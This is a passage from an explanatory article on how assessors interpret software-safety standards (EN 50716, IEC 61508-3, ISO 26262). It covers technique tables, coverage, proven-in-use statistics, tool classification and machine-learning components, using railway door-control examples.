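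Read literally, clause 4.8 also requires a supplier who drops a highly recommended technique to use an alternative. Table A.5 highly recommends performance testing for components at SIL 3, but a small component that formats a log message may have no performance requirements worth testing. A supplier who drops the technique for that reason has nothing to replace it with and so can't meet the literal requirement, although most assessors would presumably accept the explanation.

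### What the tables leave open

An entry of HR (highly recommended) for static analysis doesn't specify how much of the code the supplier must analyse, which checks it must run, or how many of the tool's warnings it may dismiss. Fusani found that some popular standards give little or no guidance on how, or how extensively, to use techniques. Developers and outside evaluators have to judge this themselves, and evaluators interpret conformance differently. Fusani adds that this can leave suppliers and system integrators confused about appointing an evaluator.

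Some of the freedom to choose techniques is deliberate. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains that the tables are meant to let engineers meet one SIL with different combinations of measures. A practical reason, according to Omron, is that no algorithm for combining techniques can guarantee success in every application. The right choice depends on the size and complexity of the software, and on the developers' experience with the techniques and the application. A team that has used one static analysis tool for ten years will probably find more faults with it than with a theorem prover it has just started using. But if experience counts, two suppliers writing the same program can properly choose different techniques, and the assessor has to judge each team's experience as well as the techniques it chose.

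The railway tables also refer to one another, sometimes with odd results. Annex A gives these examples:

- Performance testing of the whole software is mandatory at SIL 3, but the detailed table lists only HR ways of doing it. The supplier must therefore do performance testing but may use an unlisted technique if it can give a rationale.
- Dynamic testing is HR at Basic Integrity, but the detailed table ranks no technique higher than R at that level, so the supplier can choose any appropriate one.
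- Static analysis of components has no recommendation at Basic Integrity. If a supplier does it anyway, the detailed table applies, and design reviews become highly recommended.

On a strict reading, then, a supplier who volunteers for extra analysis may have more to justify than one who does none.

The table on modelling has a different problem. It lists ten HR techniques for SIL 1 to 4, including data flow diagrams, state machines and formal methods, and requires the supplier to choose at least one. It is unclear whether a supplier who chooses one must explain why it left out the other nine. Clause 4.8 excuses omissions only for an "approved combination", a term this table doesn't use. The natural reading is that no explanation is needed, because requiring "at least one" would make little sense if each of the others needed an excuse. But an assessor who insists on nine explanations could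 cite clause 4.8 in support.

### Degrees of rigour in IEC 61508-3

In the 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3, IEC added Annex C, which describes the properties that techniques should achieve. According to The Safety Critical Systems Handbook's *Meeting IEC 61508 Part 3*, the annex is intended as a framework for justifying alternatives to the listed techniques. A supplier can compare two techniques by the property each one establishes, such as the completeness of a specification, and by how firmly each establishes it. The annex provides a scale of rigour for the second comparison. The 61508 Association reproduces this scale in *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* (2023), a guide for assessors and developers.

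| Rigour | Evidence that the software has the property | Examples | Suggested minimum for |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | no objective acceptance criteria, or only limited ones | black-box testing based on judgement, field trials | SIL 1 and 2 |
| R2 | objective criteria that can give high confidence, with any exceptions justified | tests with coverage metrics, completed checklists | SIL 3, "where available" |
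| R3 | objective, systematic reasoning | formal proof | SIL 4, which calls for the highest rigour available |

The scale is most useful at SIL 3. If a supplier replaces an analysis that has measurable acceptance criteria with a review based on the reviewers' judgement, the assessor can point out that the supplier has dropped from R2 to R1. At SIL 1 and 2 the scale excludes almost nothing, since evidence without objective criteria is enough. Even at SIL 3, the phrase "where available" could refer to methods that exist somewhere or only to those the supplier's team knows how to use.

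The annex is also informative, so a supplier can ignore it and still conform. The 61508 Association describes it as written in general terms and agrees with its warning against applying it simplistically, because strengthening one property may weaken another. Defensive checks, for example, make a program less simple.

The guide tries to be more specific than the annex. Its stated aim is a "collective interpretation" that goes beyond any particular assessor's preferences, and it lists the evidence an assessor should look for under each requirement. It also allows alternative techniques that meet "the spirit" of IEC 61508, provided the assessor ensures they are appropriate for the requirement and the SIL. The supplier therefore still depends on the assessor's opinion of what counts as equivalent. The guide advises caution about its own use at SIL 3, where it calls for independent oversight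 of the assessing body, for example through accreditation. EN 50716 has no comparable scale.

### "Formal methods" as a single entry

The railway table on modelling has one row for formal methods, which are highly recommended (HR) from SIL 1 upwards. It has separate rows for Petri nets and state machines, although many engineers would call these formal methods too. IEC 61508-3 uses "formal methods" for mathematical work at any stage, from specification to verification.

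The standard recommends "formal methods", but in *The Use of Formal Methods*, Ladkin objects that the term names a class of techniques rather than a single technique. The standard also recommends reliability block diagrams, which are a specific way of calculating a system's reliability from that of its parts. An assessor can check whether a supplier has drawn such a diagram, but it is much harder to check whether a supplier has "used formal methods".

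Ladkin tests the phrase on several cases. In the first, an experienced engineer writes the requirements and the design in formal logic, then uses a theorem prover to show that the design fulfils every requirement. Most people would agree that this counts. Ladkin finds the claim more problematic if a summer intern does the same work for a university class. Most of the eminent software engineers he knows wouldn't count a design written in UML, a common diagram language, because a UML description doesn't necessarily have one precise meaning. If a trusted commercial tool then turns the UML into C code, his answer is "maybe".

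None of these would be enough to assure the software's quality. The engineer has proved something about the design, but the programmers may have implemented it badly. The requirements may omit a dangerous situation, or the team may have changed the design after the proof. The compiler may also produce machine code that doesn't do what the C code says.

Ladkin would replace the single entry with a list of 26 tasks, which he drew up and then discussed with a group of software engineers. Each task has mathematical methods mature enough for industrial use. The list includes proving that source code fulfils its design, generating tests from a formal specification, calculating the longest time a program can take to run, and checking code against a standard such as MISRA C. The assessor can then ask whether the supplier did each task. The tasks vary widely, so a supplier who has only run a MISRA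 C checker and one who has proved the whole program correct will both have done something on the list but learned very different things about their software.

In a 2012 talk, *Hot Issues in Software Safety Standardisation*, Ladkin complained that IEC 61508 treated all these methods as one. He also described a large military aircraft whose suppliers developed the software to the two highest levels of the aviation standard DO-178B. Quality did not differ significantly between the levels. The best modules had one defect in 250 lines of code and the worst had one in 10. Ladkin thought a strongly typed programming language with an adequate compiler would have prevented most of the errors. A single aircraft developed under a different standard is weak evidence about technique tables, but it supports his advice to check properties of the software directly.

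IEC moved in this direction in August 2024 with a technical specification, IEC TS 61508-3-2. It replaces the term "formal methods" with "mathematical and logical techniques", lists specific techniques, and introduces the "assurance point", which consists of two items, S1 and S2, and a mathematically provable property P of the pair. Each item can be software or documentation. For a train's speed check, S1 could be the source code, S2 the design specification, and P the statement that the code does everything the design requires. The supplier then claims to have proved P for this code and this design, and an assessor can examine that claim.

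The specification is less clear about how much proof is enough. Its scope refers to successful use of "some or all" of the assurance points, so a supplier that has completed two cannot tell whether it needs a third. According to a note in the specification, a complete proof may also be too complex for an assessor to check reliably.

### "Unambiguous graphical representation"

ISO 26262 has a similar problem with diagrams. In February 2016, Malcolm Watts, an engineer at Bosch in Australia, was reviewing an issue in the draft second edition. Table 1 of the software part recommended the "use of unambiguous graphical representation" in modelling and coding guidelines. Watts commented that a clear definition and examples would help, and his colleagues asked him to supply the examples. In *Modelling and coding guidelines*, Watts (2016) asked the engineers on a system-safety mailing list what they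 understood by the phrase and how they knew their own diagrams were unambiguous.

The replies set very different standards. Mentré (2016) considers a notation unambiguous if the meaning of every construction and combination of constructions is fully defined. SDL, a language from telecommunications, and SCADE, a commercial design language, meet this condition, but UML and its relative SysML don't. Mentré later added that a project could make UML or SysML qualify by defining the meanings itself, but would then have to adapt its tools to them.

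Tockey (2016) considered a model unambiguous if all correct implementations of it behave identically, whether a person or a tool wrote the code. Pont (2016) proposed a much easier test, because the companies he worked with on ISO 26262 projects weren't ready for formal methods. A diagram would pass if it used a finite number of symbols and came with a table explaining each one in ordinary English.

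Ladkin (2016) considered Simulink, a modelling tool widely used in the car industry, unambiguous in practice because there is only one simulator and a model means whatever that simulator does with it. Mentré objected that the order in which state machines run can depend on the order in which someone drew them, and Ladkin agreed. Two diagrams that look the same could therefore behave differently. Ladkin asked a specialist about Statecharts, a notation for state machines, and reported that it has several dialects and that the versions in UML and Simulink are not deterministic.

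An assessor could defend different verdicts on a UML state diagram of the lane-keeping controller that comes with a page explaining the boxes and arrows. Pont would accept it. Mentré would want to know whether the page also explains what happens when two arrows leave the same box and both conditions are true. If it doesn't, one programmer may check the "driver is steering" arrow first and another the "lane lost" arrow, which makes the diagram ambiguous by Tockey's test.

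Clause 5.4.2 in the published 2018 edition of ISO 26262's software part partly answers the question by making "an unambiguous and comprehensible definition" one of the criteria for selecting a design, modelling or programming language. An example mentions unambiguous syntax and semantics, "or restriction to configuration of the development environment". The first option is close to Mentré's view, and the second could allow a tool such as Simulink if the project fixes its settings. But the standard treats examples as guidance only, so an assessor doesn't have to accept either.

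### Test coverage with justified gaps

Coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Suppose a line of door software locks the doors if the speed is above 5 km/h or the brakes are off. A single test at 10 km/h with the brakes on executes the locking instruction, which is enough for statement coverage. Branch coverage also needs a test in which the doors stay unlocked, for example at 3 km/h with the brakes on. These two tests would still miss a fault in how the software reads the brakes, because the brakes are on in both. Compound condition coverage covers the speed and brake conditions separately, so it also needs a test with the brakes off.

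At SIL 1 and 2, EN 50716 highly recommends statement coverage. At SIL 3 and 4, it also highly recommends branch, compound condition, data flow and path coverage. For coverage of individual components at these levels, the table suggests branch coverage with either compound condition or data flow coverage, or else path coverage alone. Path coverage is rarely practical for larger components. A component with 40 independent yes-or-no decisions in a row has 2⁴⁰ paths, about 1.1 trillion, and testing them all at a thousand per second would take about 35 years.

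The table doesn't specify a required coverage percentage. From SIL 1 upwards, the supplier must develop "a quantified measure of coverage", which can help in judging how much confidence to place in the tests. A note states that a high percentage is usually difficult to achieve and suggests ways to reach "sufficient" coverage with fewer tests. On the narrowest reading, a supplier who measures 60% branch coverage and reports it accurately has met the table's requirement.

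Another requirement under the table limits this freedom. If testing some code isn't practicable, the supplier must use a suitable technique, such as static analysis, to show that the code is correct. Suppose a SIL 3 component has 400 branches and the tests reach 388, or 97%. The other 12 are defensive checks that run only if the memory holds an impossible value. The supplier argues that no normal input can trigger them and submits a static analysis. One assessor accepts this, but another replies that a tester could use a debugger to put an impossible value in memory, so testing is practicable and the supplier must test the checks.

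The standard contributes to this difficulty because every approved combination in the architecture table includes defensive programming, which produces code that ordinary tests can't reach. A supplier that follows the table closely will probably have lower coverage than one that writes fewer checks, although its software may be safer. An assessor therefore learns more from a list explaining each of the 12 gaps than from the 97% figure.

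### One justification, two assessors

A supplier is developing a SIL 3 component that applies a train's emergency brake when the train exceeds the speed limit. For analysis and testing, the supplier uses the approved combination of static analysis, dynamic testing and test coverage, so it does not have to justify leaving out formal proof.

Choosing static analysis leads to a detailed table that lists four highly recommended (HR) techniques at SIL 3 and no approved combinations. The supplier carries out control flow analysis, software error effect analysis and walkthroughs, but omits data flow analysis, which traces where each variable gets its value and where the program uses it. Clause 4.8 therefore requires the supplier to record a rationale for the omission. The supplier writes in its quality assurance plan that data flow analysis mainly finds variables that the program reads before giving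 them a value. Its coding standard prevents this by requiring programmers to set every variable to zero when they create it, and a script rejects any code that breaks the rule. The component has only 40 variables, and two engineers looked at all of them in the walkthroughs.

The first assessor accepts the rationale. The supplier has named the fault that the omitted technique would find and has prevented it by other means, with a second check by people. The plan records this in detail, as clause 4.8 requires.

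The second assessor reads the same paragraph and rejects it. Setting variables to zero keeps the program from reading an empty variable, but it may still read that zero in place of a measured speed. If the comparison runs before the first sensor reading arrives, the software treats the train as stationary and doesn't brake. Data flow analysis could have shown that the initial zero can reach the comparison. The walkthroughs might have caught this too, but the engineers kept no record of which paths they followed. The table also lists walkthroughs as a separate, highly recommended technique, so the supplier is counting the same work twice.

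The second assessor has found a real danger, and most engineers would want the supplier to deal with it. But neither assessor has misread EN 50716. Both agree that the supplier recorded a rationale, and Annex A lets each of them decide whether to accept it. The standard lacks a criterion for what a substitute must establish to count as equivalent to the technique it replaces. The supplier passes if a substitute for data flow analysis must ensure that no variable is read before it has a value, but fails if the substitute must show that only the intended values can reach each use of a variable, on every path through the code.

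Clause 4.9 wouldn't settle the matter even if it applied to techniques in the tables, because its criteria are the requirement and objective of the subclause, which are much broader than data flow. Annex C of IEC 61508-3 would help with half of the problem. It suggests R2 at SIL 3, but walkthroughs without objective criteria are only R1. The supplier could raise them to R2 with a checklist of the 40 variables and a record of every place where the code uses each one. The two assessors would still have to agree on what the engineers should look for at each place.

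They could write that into the assessment plan before the supplier starts work, since the plan has to contain pass/fail criteria anyway. For a component this small, though, running the data flow analysis would probably be quicker.

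## Accepting reused software and development tools

Technique tables help a supplier that is writing new software. But the supplier on the door-control project may want to use an existing operating system whose programmers didn't choose their techniques from these tables. It also needs a compiler and other tools that won't run on the train. The standards have separate rules for accepting reused software and tools. For reused software, the evidence is often a record of past use, and the standards don't specify how much past use is enough or how similar it must be to the new use.

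### Railway software: clauses 4.11 and 7.3.4.7

EN 50716 defines pre-existing software as software developed before the application in question. According to a note, this includes commercial software, open-source software, and earlier software that doesn't follow EN 50716 or any version of EN 50128 or EN 50657. A project may treat software developed to either of those older standards as conforming under clause 4.11, and such software is exempt from the rules on pre-existing software.

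The exemption covers "any version", so a component written to the 2001 edition of EN 50128 qualifies even if it wouldn't satisfy today's tables. Clause 4.11 doesn't mention integrity levels or specify what proof the supplier needs. Suppose the door project, at SIL 2, reuses a speed filter that another team developed to SIL 1 in 2005. Under clause 4.11 alone, the supplier could count the filter as compliant. An assessor could object that SIL 1 is too low under clause 6.4.4.2, the rule for relying on an earlier assessment. But that clause concerns software with an assessment report, and the supplier may have only its own records.

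All other pre-existing software comes under clause 7.3.4.7. At every level, the supplier must document the requirements the software must fulfil, its interfaces, and the assumptions about its environment. The supplier must also include the software when validating the whole and provide a "sufficiently precise" and complete description of it. At SIL 3 and 4, the supplier must also analyse how the software could fail, plan how to detect those failures, and verify that the system is protected from them.

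Clause 7.3.4.7 sets no requirements for how the software was developed. In principle, an operating system written by volunteers could be used at SIL 4 if the rest of the system catches its failures. Clause 1.5 supports this reading, because it allows pre-existing software that meets clause 7.3.4.7 and a clause on traceability. Clause 6.5.4.13, on external suppliers, supports the opposite reading. It requires previously developed software to be "compliant with the required software integrity level", and EN 50716 defines that level by the techniques it requires. An assessor who relies on this clause would ask the operating system's vendor for evidence of SIL 2 techniques, which the vendor probably doesn't have. The first reading seems better, since clause 7.3.4.7 would have little purpose if all reused software had to be developed with those techniques.

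Clause 7.3.4.7 ends by allowing "statistical evidence" in the validation strategy. It gives no number of hours and no confidence level.

### The three routes in IEC 61508-3

IEC 61508-3 offers three ways to accept an existing piece of software:

- Route 1S: the software was developed in compliance with IEC 61508.
- Route 2S: the software is "proven in use", meaning that its operating history shows it is reliable enough.
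- Route 3S: an assessment shows that the software is good enough although its development did not comply.

A supplier can combine these routes. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023) gives the example of a release with a long operating history. The supplier uses route 2S for that release, route 3S for the changes made since, and route 1S for all future work. The software also needs a safety manual that lists its known problems, its assumptions and the rules for using it.

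Route 3S involves the most engineering. The supplier writes requirements for the software in its new application and a design specification precise enough to be checked against those requirements. It then reviews and tests all parts of the code. If the software has functions the project doesn't need, the supplier must show that they can't interfere, for example because they have been removed or disabled.

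The 61508 Association's *Proven in Use* (2023) describes the requirements of Route 2S as "very demanding", although the route looks easier. The evidence for a device must include recorded hours of use and a formal system for collecting failure data that separates safe from dangerous failures. For software, the association's assessment guide also calls for auditable counts of copies in use. Bulk sales of untraceable licences don't count, because nobody can show that the buyers ran the software.

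For the conditions of route 2S, part 3 of the standard refers readers to a clause in part 2. IEC pointed out in 2016 that part 2 covers complete systems, including their hardware, but excludes software, so a supplier who follows the reference finds requirements that were not written for software. IEC published a technical specification, IEC TS 61508-3-1, to replace those requirements.

### How many hours are enough

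If software fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, a supplier needs a failure-free period that software with a rate of λ would have only a 5% chance of completing. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives a T of about 3/λ. For 99% confidence, T is about 4.6/λ.

A limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour therefore requires about 3 × 10⁸ hours of operation. Even 10,000 machines running continuously would need about three and a half years to accumulate that many.

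Each SIL covers a range of rates, so the supplier also has to know which end of the range to use.

| SIL | Hours at 95%, using the highest rate in the band | Hours at 95%, using the lowest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 3 million |
| 2 | 3 million | 30 million |
| 3 | 30 million | 300 million |
| 4 | 300 million | 3 billion |

A record of 30 million hours supports SIL 3 if the required hours are calculated from the highest failure rate in each SIL's range, but only SIL 2 if they are calculated from the lowest. *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013) uses the highest rate and asks for 3 million hours at SIL 2. It labels this 90% confidence, but the formula gives 95%. A table in part 7 of IEC 61508 uses the lowest rate, as the chip maker Analog Devices explains in *The Math Behind Proven in Use*. Analog Devices suggests a possible reason for this stricter choice, which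 is that a component is only one part of a safety function and so may account for only a tenth of the function's allowed failure rate.

The failure rate that an operating record can support also depends on the confidence level required. Half a million failure-free hours give 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour, 39% that it is below 10⁻⁶, and 5% that it is below 10⁻⁷. Part 7 of IEC 61508 has figures for 95% and 99% confidence, but it is only guidance, and Ladkin complained in 2012 that the standard doesn't indicate which confidence levels are acceptable.

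Even decades of operation without a failure may support only a low safety integrity level (SIL). Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, recalls reviewing a company's claim that its software was fit for new American nuclear reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure. One copy running continuously for 50 years accumulates 438,000 hours. With no failures, this shows at 95% confidence a failure rate below about 7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the SIL 1 band. Claiming a higher SIL would require many copies, all with equally good records.

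### What the calculation takes for granted

The formula is valid only if the software will receive the same mix of inputs as before, someone noticed every failure, and the version is unchanged. The standards and guides differ most on the first condition.

| Document | How close the new use must be to the old |
|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010) | operating conditions "sufficiently close to" the earlier ones |
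| The 61508 Association's software guide | a "similar" operational profile |
| The 61508 Association's *Proven in Use* | a "clearly comparable" application |
| IEC TS 61508-3-1 | identical hardware, and inputs with the same relative frequency |
| EN 50716 | assumptions about the environment documented, and at SIL 3 and 4 shown to hold |

Only the technical specification comes close to meeting the mathematical requirements. IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis of any differences in operating environment, but according to Analog Devices it does not indicate which differences might matter.

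Suppliers rarely hear about every failure. Users restart a device and forget about it, or a backup takes over and hides the fault. If only one failure in five reaches the supplier, a record with no reported failures has to be five times as long, or 15/λ hours, to support the same claim. Because of this under-reporting, the 61508 Association requires suppliers to justify their estimate of the true fault rate, but lets them choose the method. Operating hours can also be overstated, since some of the units sold may be spares in a warehouse.

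The third condition is awkward because good suppliers fix faults. If version 1.3 has run for 20 million hours and version 1.4 for 10 million, they can be counted together as 30 million only if the changes introduced no new faults. The association accepts an unbroken series of releases as one if the supplier has a "quantitative justification", but doesn't explain how to calculate one. It also wants evidence that fault density is declining, and a decline usually means the software has been changing. Adapting old code for a new application, as happened with the signalling on the Cambrian line in Wales, breaks the condition altogether.

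Assessors may also disagree about what to do after a failure. Statistically, one failure raises the operating hours needed for 95% confidence from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ. But Analog Devices reports that some people consider any systematic failure unacceptable and want the supplier to fix the cause and start counting again from zero. All software failures are systematic, so on that view a supplier with 50 million hours and one failure can't count any of those hours.

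### The dispute over "proven in use"

Ladkin's essay illustrates the danger of loose conditions with an imaginary temperature sensor. Version 1.4 of its software has run in 100 sensors for a year, for a total of over half a million hours without a dangerous failure. The supplier now wants to use the software at SIL 1 in a new plant, in sensors where a discontinued chip has been replaced. The old plants normally ran at about 100 °C. When they occasionally reached 500 °C, the operators shut them down and restarted the sensors. The new plant runs at such temperatures for a few hours every day.

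The assessor accepts the conditions as similar enough, since both are within the sensor's specification. But the new chip reports more errors in the heat, sometimes four at once, and the third time this happens, the software's error log overflows and the software stops. In the old plants, a restart had always cleared the log before it could overflow. The sensor now fails about every two weeks, although SIL 1 allows one dangerous failure in roughly 11 years.

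In the essay, the supplier repairs the software, verifies it thoroughly and collects another half-million hours of operation in the harsher environment. A customer then asks for SIL 2, which needs 3 million hours. The supplier has to refuse, so the customer buys from a competitor who followed the required development process but has much poorer operating records and knows less about how its product behaves. The competitor's assessor is right to approve the product under IEC 61508, because Route 1S requires no operating history.

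The German national committee proposed much stricter conditions for route 2S. Ladkin, who worked on them, admitted in 2012 that they seemed "a hugely high hurdle" and that few companies, if any, had the detailed records they required. The next year he called the existing provisions inadequate, but said nobody knew how to meet the statistical requirements and still reach a practical judgement about existing software. In the essay, he suggests modelling the software as a Markov process, which moves from one state to another with certain probabilities. A supplier could estimate those probabilities from its records and calculate the expected rate of dangerous failures. Ladkin leaves open whether this would work, and it would still miss any dangerous path the software had never taken.

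IEC TS 61508-3-1 has much in common with the German proposal. The IEC specification requires the supplier to document every combination of inputs, order of function calls and timing that the new application will use. All of these must have occurred in the earlier use, with the same relative frequency. Taken literally, this is impossible for most software. Four 16-bit inputs alone have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, and trying a million a second would take over half a million years. A note suggests dividing the inputs into groups, but then someone has to decide which inputs are similar enough to belong in the same group.

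The specification also requires the supplier to estimate its confidence in the tests and show that this confidence is "appropriate", but it gives no figure. It covers only SIL 1 and 2. The 61508 Association's software guide, by contrast, recommends "confidence in use" arguments wherever possible at SIL 3. That may refer to supporting evidence rather than a full route 2S claim, but a supplier could easily read it as permission to make such a claim.

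In June 2026, IEC still listed the 2016 specification as published. Its text stays unchanged until the stability date of 2027. IEC intended the new conditions for a future revision of part 3. Until that revision appears, a supplier can claim conformance to the 2010 edition under its looser wording.

### Reused software in cars

Part 8 of ISO 26262 has two routes for accepting existing software. In component qualification, the supplier specifies what the component must do, lists its known faults, and tests it under normal and failure conditions. The other route is a proven-in-use argument based on field data.

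In ISO 26262, the service hours required for that argument are χ²/(2λ), in the notation used above, where χ² comes from a standard statistical table and depends on the confidence level and the number of failures. According to Analog Devices, the standard requires only 70% confidence. For a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour with no failures, 70% confidence requires 12 million hours, compared with 30 million at 95%. With one failure, the requirements rise to about 24 million and 47 million hours. A component with 30 million hours and one failure would therefore meet the automotive requirement but fall well short at 95%.

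Neither route suits a large open-source program not written for cars. ISO published a separate specification for such software, ISO/PAS 8926, in January 2024, and it was still current in August 2026. The supplier first classifies the software and analyses the impact of using it. For Class II software, the supplier must also evaluate whether the software is suitable and verify its use. Annex B gives examples of how to measure complexity but is only informative, so two suppliers could measure the same program differently. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 doesn't refer to ISO/PAS 8926, so an assessor working strictly to that edition doesn't have to accept it.

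Linux is a good test of all these rules because it has so many operating hours. About 180,000 machines would accumulate 30 million hours in a week, and far more machines than that run Linux. But most are servers, phones and routers, whose hardware and inputs differ from those of a train computer, and few owners report crashes in a form that an assessor could use. Developers also release a new version of the kernel, the core of the system, every two to three months. Under IEC TS 61508-3-1, the supplier could count only hours on identical hardware with the same pattern of use, which might leave only the hours from its own trials.

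Route 3S would require reviews and tests of every part of a kernel with tens of millions of lines, so the supplier would first have to remove most of the code. At SIL 2, clause 7.3.4.7 of EN 50716 is much easier to meet on the more lenient reading. The supplier could describe only the functions it uses, state its assumptions and validate the complete door system. The same version of Linux could then be acceptable on a train but fail under IEC 61508 at the same SIL.

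### Tools that never run on the train

A faulty compiler can introduce a fault into a correct program, and a faulty test tool can miss an existing one. IEC 61508 and EN 50716 sort tools into three classes by the effects their faults could have. CENELEC's requirements for SIL 1 to 4 increase with the class.

| Class | Effect on the software | Examples | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | produces nothing that contributes to the executable code | text editor | choose a suitable tool |
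| T2 | can miss a fault but can't create one | static analyser, coverage meter | also justify the choice, have a manual and control versions |
| T3 | produces output that contributes to the executable code | compiler | also show that the output is correct or that errors in it are detected |

The supplier can validate a T3 tool, compare its output with that of a different tool, or rely on a history of successful use. The supplier needs only "sufficient qualitative evidence" of that history, so it doesn't have to count hours of use as it would for a statistical claim about the software itself.

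The boundary between T1 and T3 is uncertain. A text editor produces source code, which surely contributes to the executable program, but a note lists text editors under T1, probably because programmers can see what they have typed. A machine-learning coding assistant that writes code inside the editor would be harder to classify.

Version control tools are a more ordinary example. Suppose two programmers change the same file of door software, and the tool merges their changes automatically. The merged file compiles but has lost a line that checks the speed. One assessor puts the tool in T1 because IEC 61508 lists configuration control tools there. Another puts it in T3 because EN 50716 doesn't include such tools in its T1 examples and the compiler reads the merged file, so the tool's output contributes to the executable code. Under T3, the supplier needs evidence that merges are correct.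 Both classifications are defensible, but a rule that someone must review every merged file would probably satisfy both assessors, since EN 50716 accepts checking a tool's output as evidence for T3.

ISO 26262 makes such checks part of the classification. The supplier first asks whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce a fault or fail to detect one. If so, it rates how likely the project is to prevent or detect the malfunction. High confidence gives tool confidence level TCL1, and the tool needs no qualification. Medium confidence gives TCL2 and anything lower gives TCL3. Tools at these two levels need qualification, and the recommended methods depend on both the level and the ASIL. The version control tool could be TCL1 in a project that reviews every merge and TCL3 in one that doesn't. Two assessors of the same project could still disagree about whether its reviews deserve "high"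 or "medium" confidence, because the standard doesn't attach numbers to these words.

EN 50716 also appears inconsistent about tools used in operation. It lists "a tool to change set-points during system operation" as an example of T3, but section 6.7.1 excludes tools that contribute to the system's intended functions after deployment and treats them as ordinary software. A maintenance laptop that changes the door-locking threshold from 5 km/h to 3 km/h fits the T3 example closely. But if an assessor decides it contributes to the door function, the supplier has to develop the laptop's program to the required integrity level instead of justifying it as a tool.

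Each time a tool is updated, the supplier must again decide whether it is acceptable. EN 50716 lets a supplier reuse evidence from an earlier version of a tool if the new version is "unlikely to contain significant new, unknown faults". The 61508 Association warns that nobody can assume this of a complex tool such as a compiler. It suggests compiling an earlier version of the application with both the old and new compilers, then running the same tests on both builds.

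## Judging software that contains machine learning

Nobody writes the part of a machine-learning system that makes the decisions, whereas somebody wrote the code of reused software to do a particular job, even though its records may be missing. Engineers build a program with adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training algorithm adjusts them until the program gives mostly correct answers on a large set of examples. The functional-safety standards assume that a supplier can trace every requirement through the design into the code. A supplier cannot do this for a trained model, and the standards have few rules for what could replace such tracing.

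Suppose the door-control project adds a camera above each door. Before the train departs, a neural network (a common kind of trained model) checks the picture for a person, coat or bag trapped in the doors. If it detects none, the train may leave. Analysts have rated this function SIL 2. The network has two million weights, and the supplier trained it on 100,000 labelled pictures.

### Clauses that lose their meaning

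A reader can trace the locking function's requirement, "doors stay locked above 5 km/h", to a few lines of code. The supplier can link the camera's requirement, "detect a strap 2 cm wide", to the training pictures that show straps, but nobody can point to the weights that detect them. CENELEC acknowledges in Annex C of EN 50716 that machine learning doesn't break system requirements down into traceable components. Yet Annex A highly recommends traceability at SIL 1 and 2 and makes it mandatory at SIL 3 and 4. At SIL 2, the supplier could offer the links to pictures as an alternative and record a rationale. At SIL 3, it would have to persuade the assessor that such links count as traceability.

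Code reviewers must decide whether the network's two million weights count as source code, which EN 50716 requires to be "readable, understandable and testable". The program that runs the network can easily meet this requirement, since it may be only a few hundred lines that multiply and add numbers, but the weights can't meet it if they count as source code.

The supplier could argue that the weights are application data, the standard's term for data that configure a general program, such as a track layout. Application data have their own technique table, where the approved combination at SIL 1 and 2 is a tabular specification method plus functional testing. On a generous reading, the supplier could put the weights in a table and test the network, and the assessor would have to accept that choice of techniques. The committee is very unlikely to have intended this, and the term in Annex C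 for the result of training is "trained software". But Annex C is informative, so an assessor can't cite it as a requirement when rejecting the argument.

Structural coverage becomes too easy to achieve. The same multiplications run whatever the picture shows, so the program executes nearly every line on a single picture, and the supplier could then report close to 100% statement coverage. Every approved combination for component testing from SIL 1 upwards includes code coverage, so the supplier would score very well on a measure that is almost worthless here. Data flow analysis has the same weakness, because it may confirm that the program sets each variable before reading it, but this doesn't show whether the network recognises a strap.

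EN 50716 allows other coverage criteria if the supplier can justify them. The supplier could list the situations the camera will meet. For example, 5 kinds of weather, 4 kinds of light, 10 types of object and 3 levels of crowding make 600 combinations. Testing 570 of them would give 95% coverage. But that figure depends on the list, and it would not fall if the supplier hadn't thought to include dog leads.

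Annex C describes four problems that CENELEC isn't confident anyone can solve, either with existing techniques or with those now under development:

- The training data must be complete and accurate enough that an unrepresented situation is unlikely to occur in service.
- Nobody can analyse the structure of the trained software, so static analysis can't make up for gaps in testing.
- The supplier must show that the network has learned the correct function, although the main advantage of machine learning is that it generalises to cases nobody defined beforehand.
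- A small change in a picture can completely change the answer, because the network relies on statistical correlations rather than causes.

The last two could easily affect the door camera. If most pictures of trapped coats were taken during rush hour, the network may have learned that an empty platform means clear doors. It would then pass any test that used pictures from the same source.

### Clauses that still apply

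Much of EN 50716 applies to software that contains machine learning as it does to other software. According to Annex C, building the model and programming the training algorithm are conventional software engineering, so the supplier must develop this software to the function's SIL. The computer that runs the network also needs ordinary platform software. Testers can check interfaces and response times, and run the network on pictures it has never processed. Configuration management is mandatory at every level, and for the camera it would have to cover the training pictures and settings as well as the program.

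The maintenance clauses apply too, but they are harder to use. Before any change, the supplier must decide whether it is major or minor, and from SIL 1 upwards the assessor evaluates that decision. Suppose the supplier adds 500 pictures of dog leads and retrains the network. The change looks minor, but retraining can alter all two million weights, and the network may miss umbrellas it used to detect. EN 50716 sometimes allows a supplier to revalidate only the components it has changed. Here the changed component is the whole network, so all the earlier test results are in doubt.

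Annex C concludes that suppliers will need to supplement and enhance the existing techniques, but doesn't specify how. An assessor therefore has no criterion for judging the weights, though they can check almost everything else.

### Entry 13 in the railway table

"Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" is entry 13 in Table A.3, the software architecture table of EN 50716. The table gives it a dash (no recommendation) at Basic Integrity and NR (not recommended) at all four SILs. Backward recovery, in which a program returns to an earlier saved state after a fault, has the same ratings.

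As with any NR technique, the supplier may still use machine learning if it records a rationale. For the door camera, the supplier might write that no conventional program can recognise a thin strap reliably. That explains why it wants a network, but doesn't show that the network is safe. EN 50716 doesn't specify whether the rationale must show safety or only explain the choice. An assessor who wants it to show safety could point to Annex C, where CENELEC writes that the four problems "have to be overcome" before machine learning becomes a viable technique under the standard. The supplier could reply that Annex C is only guidance.

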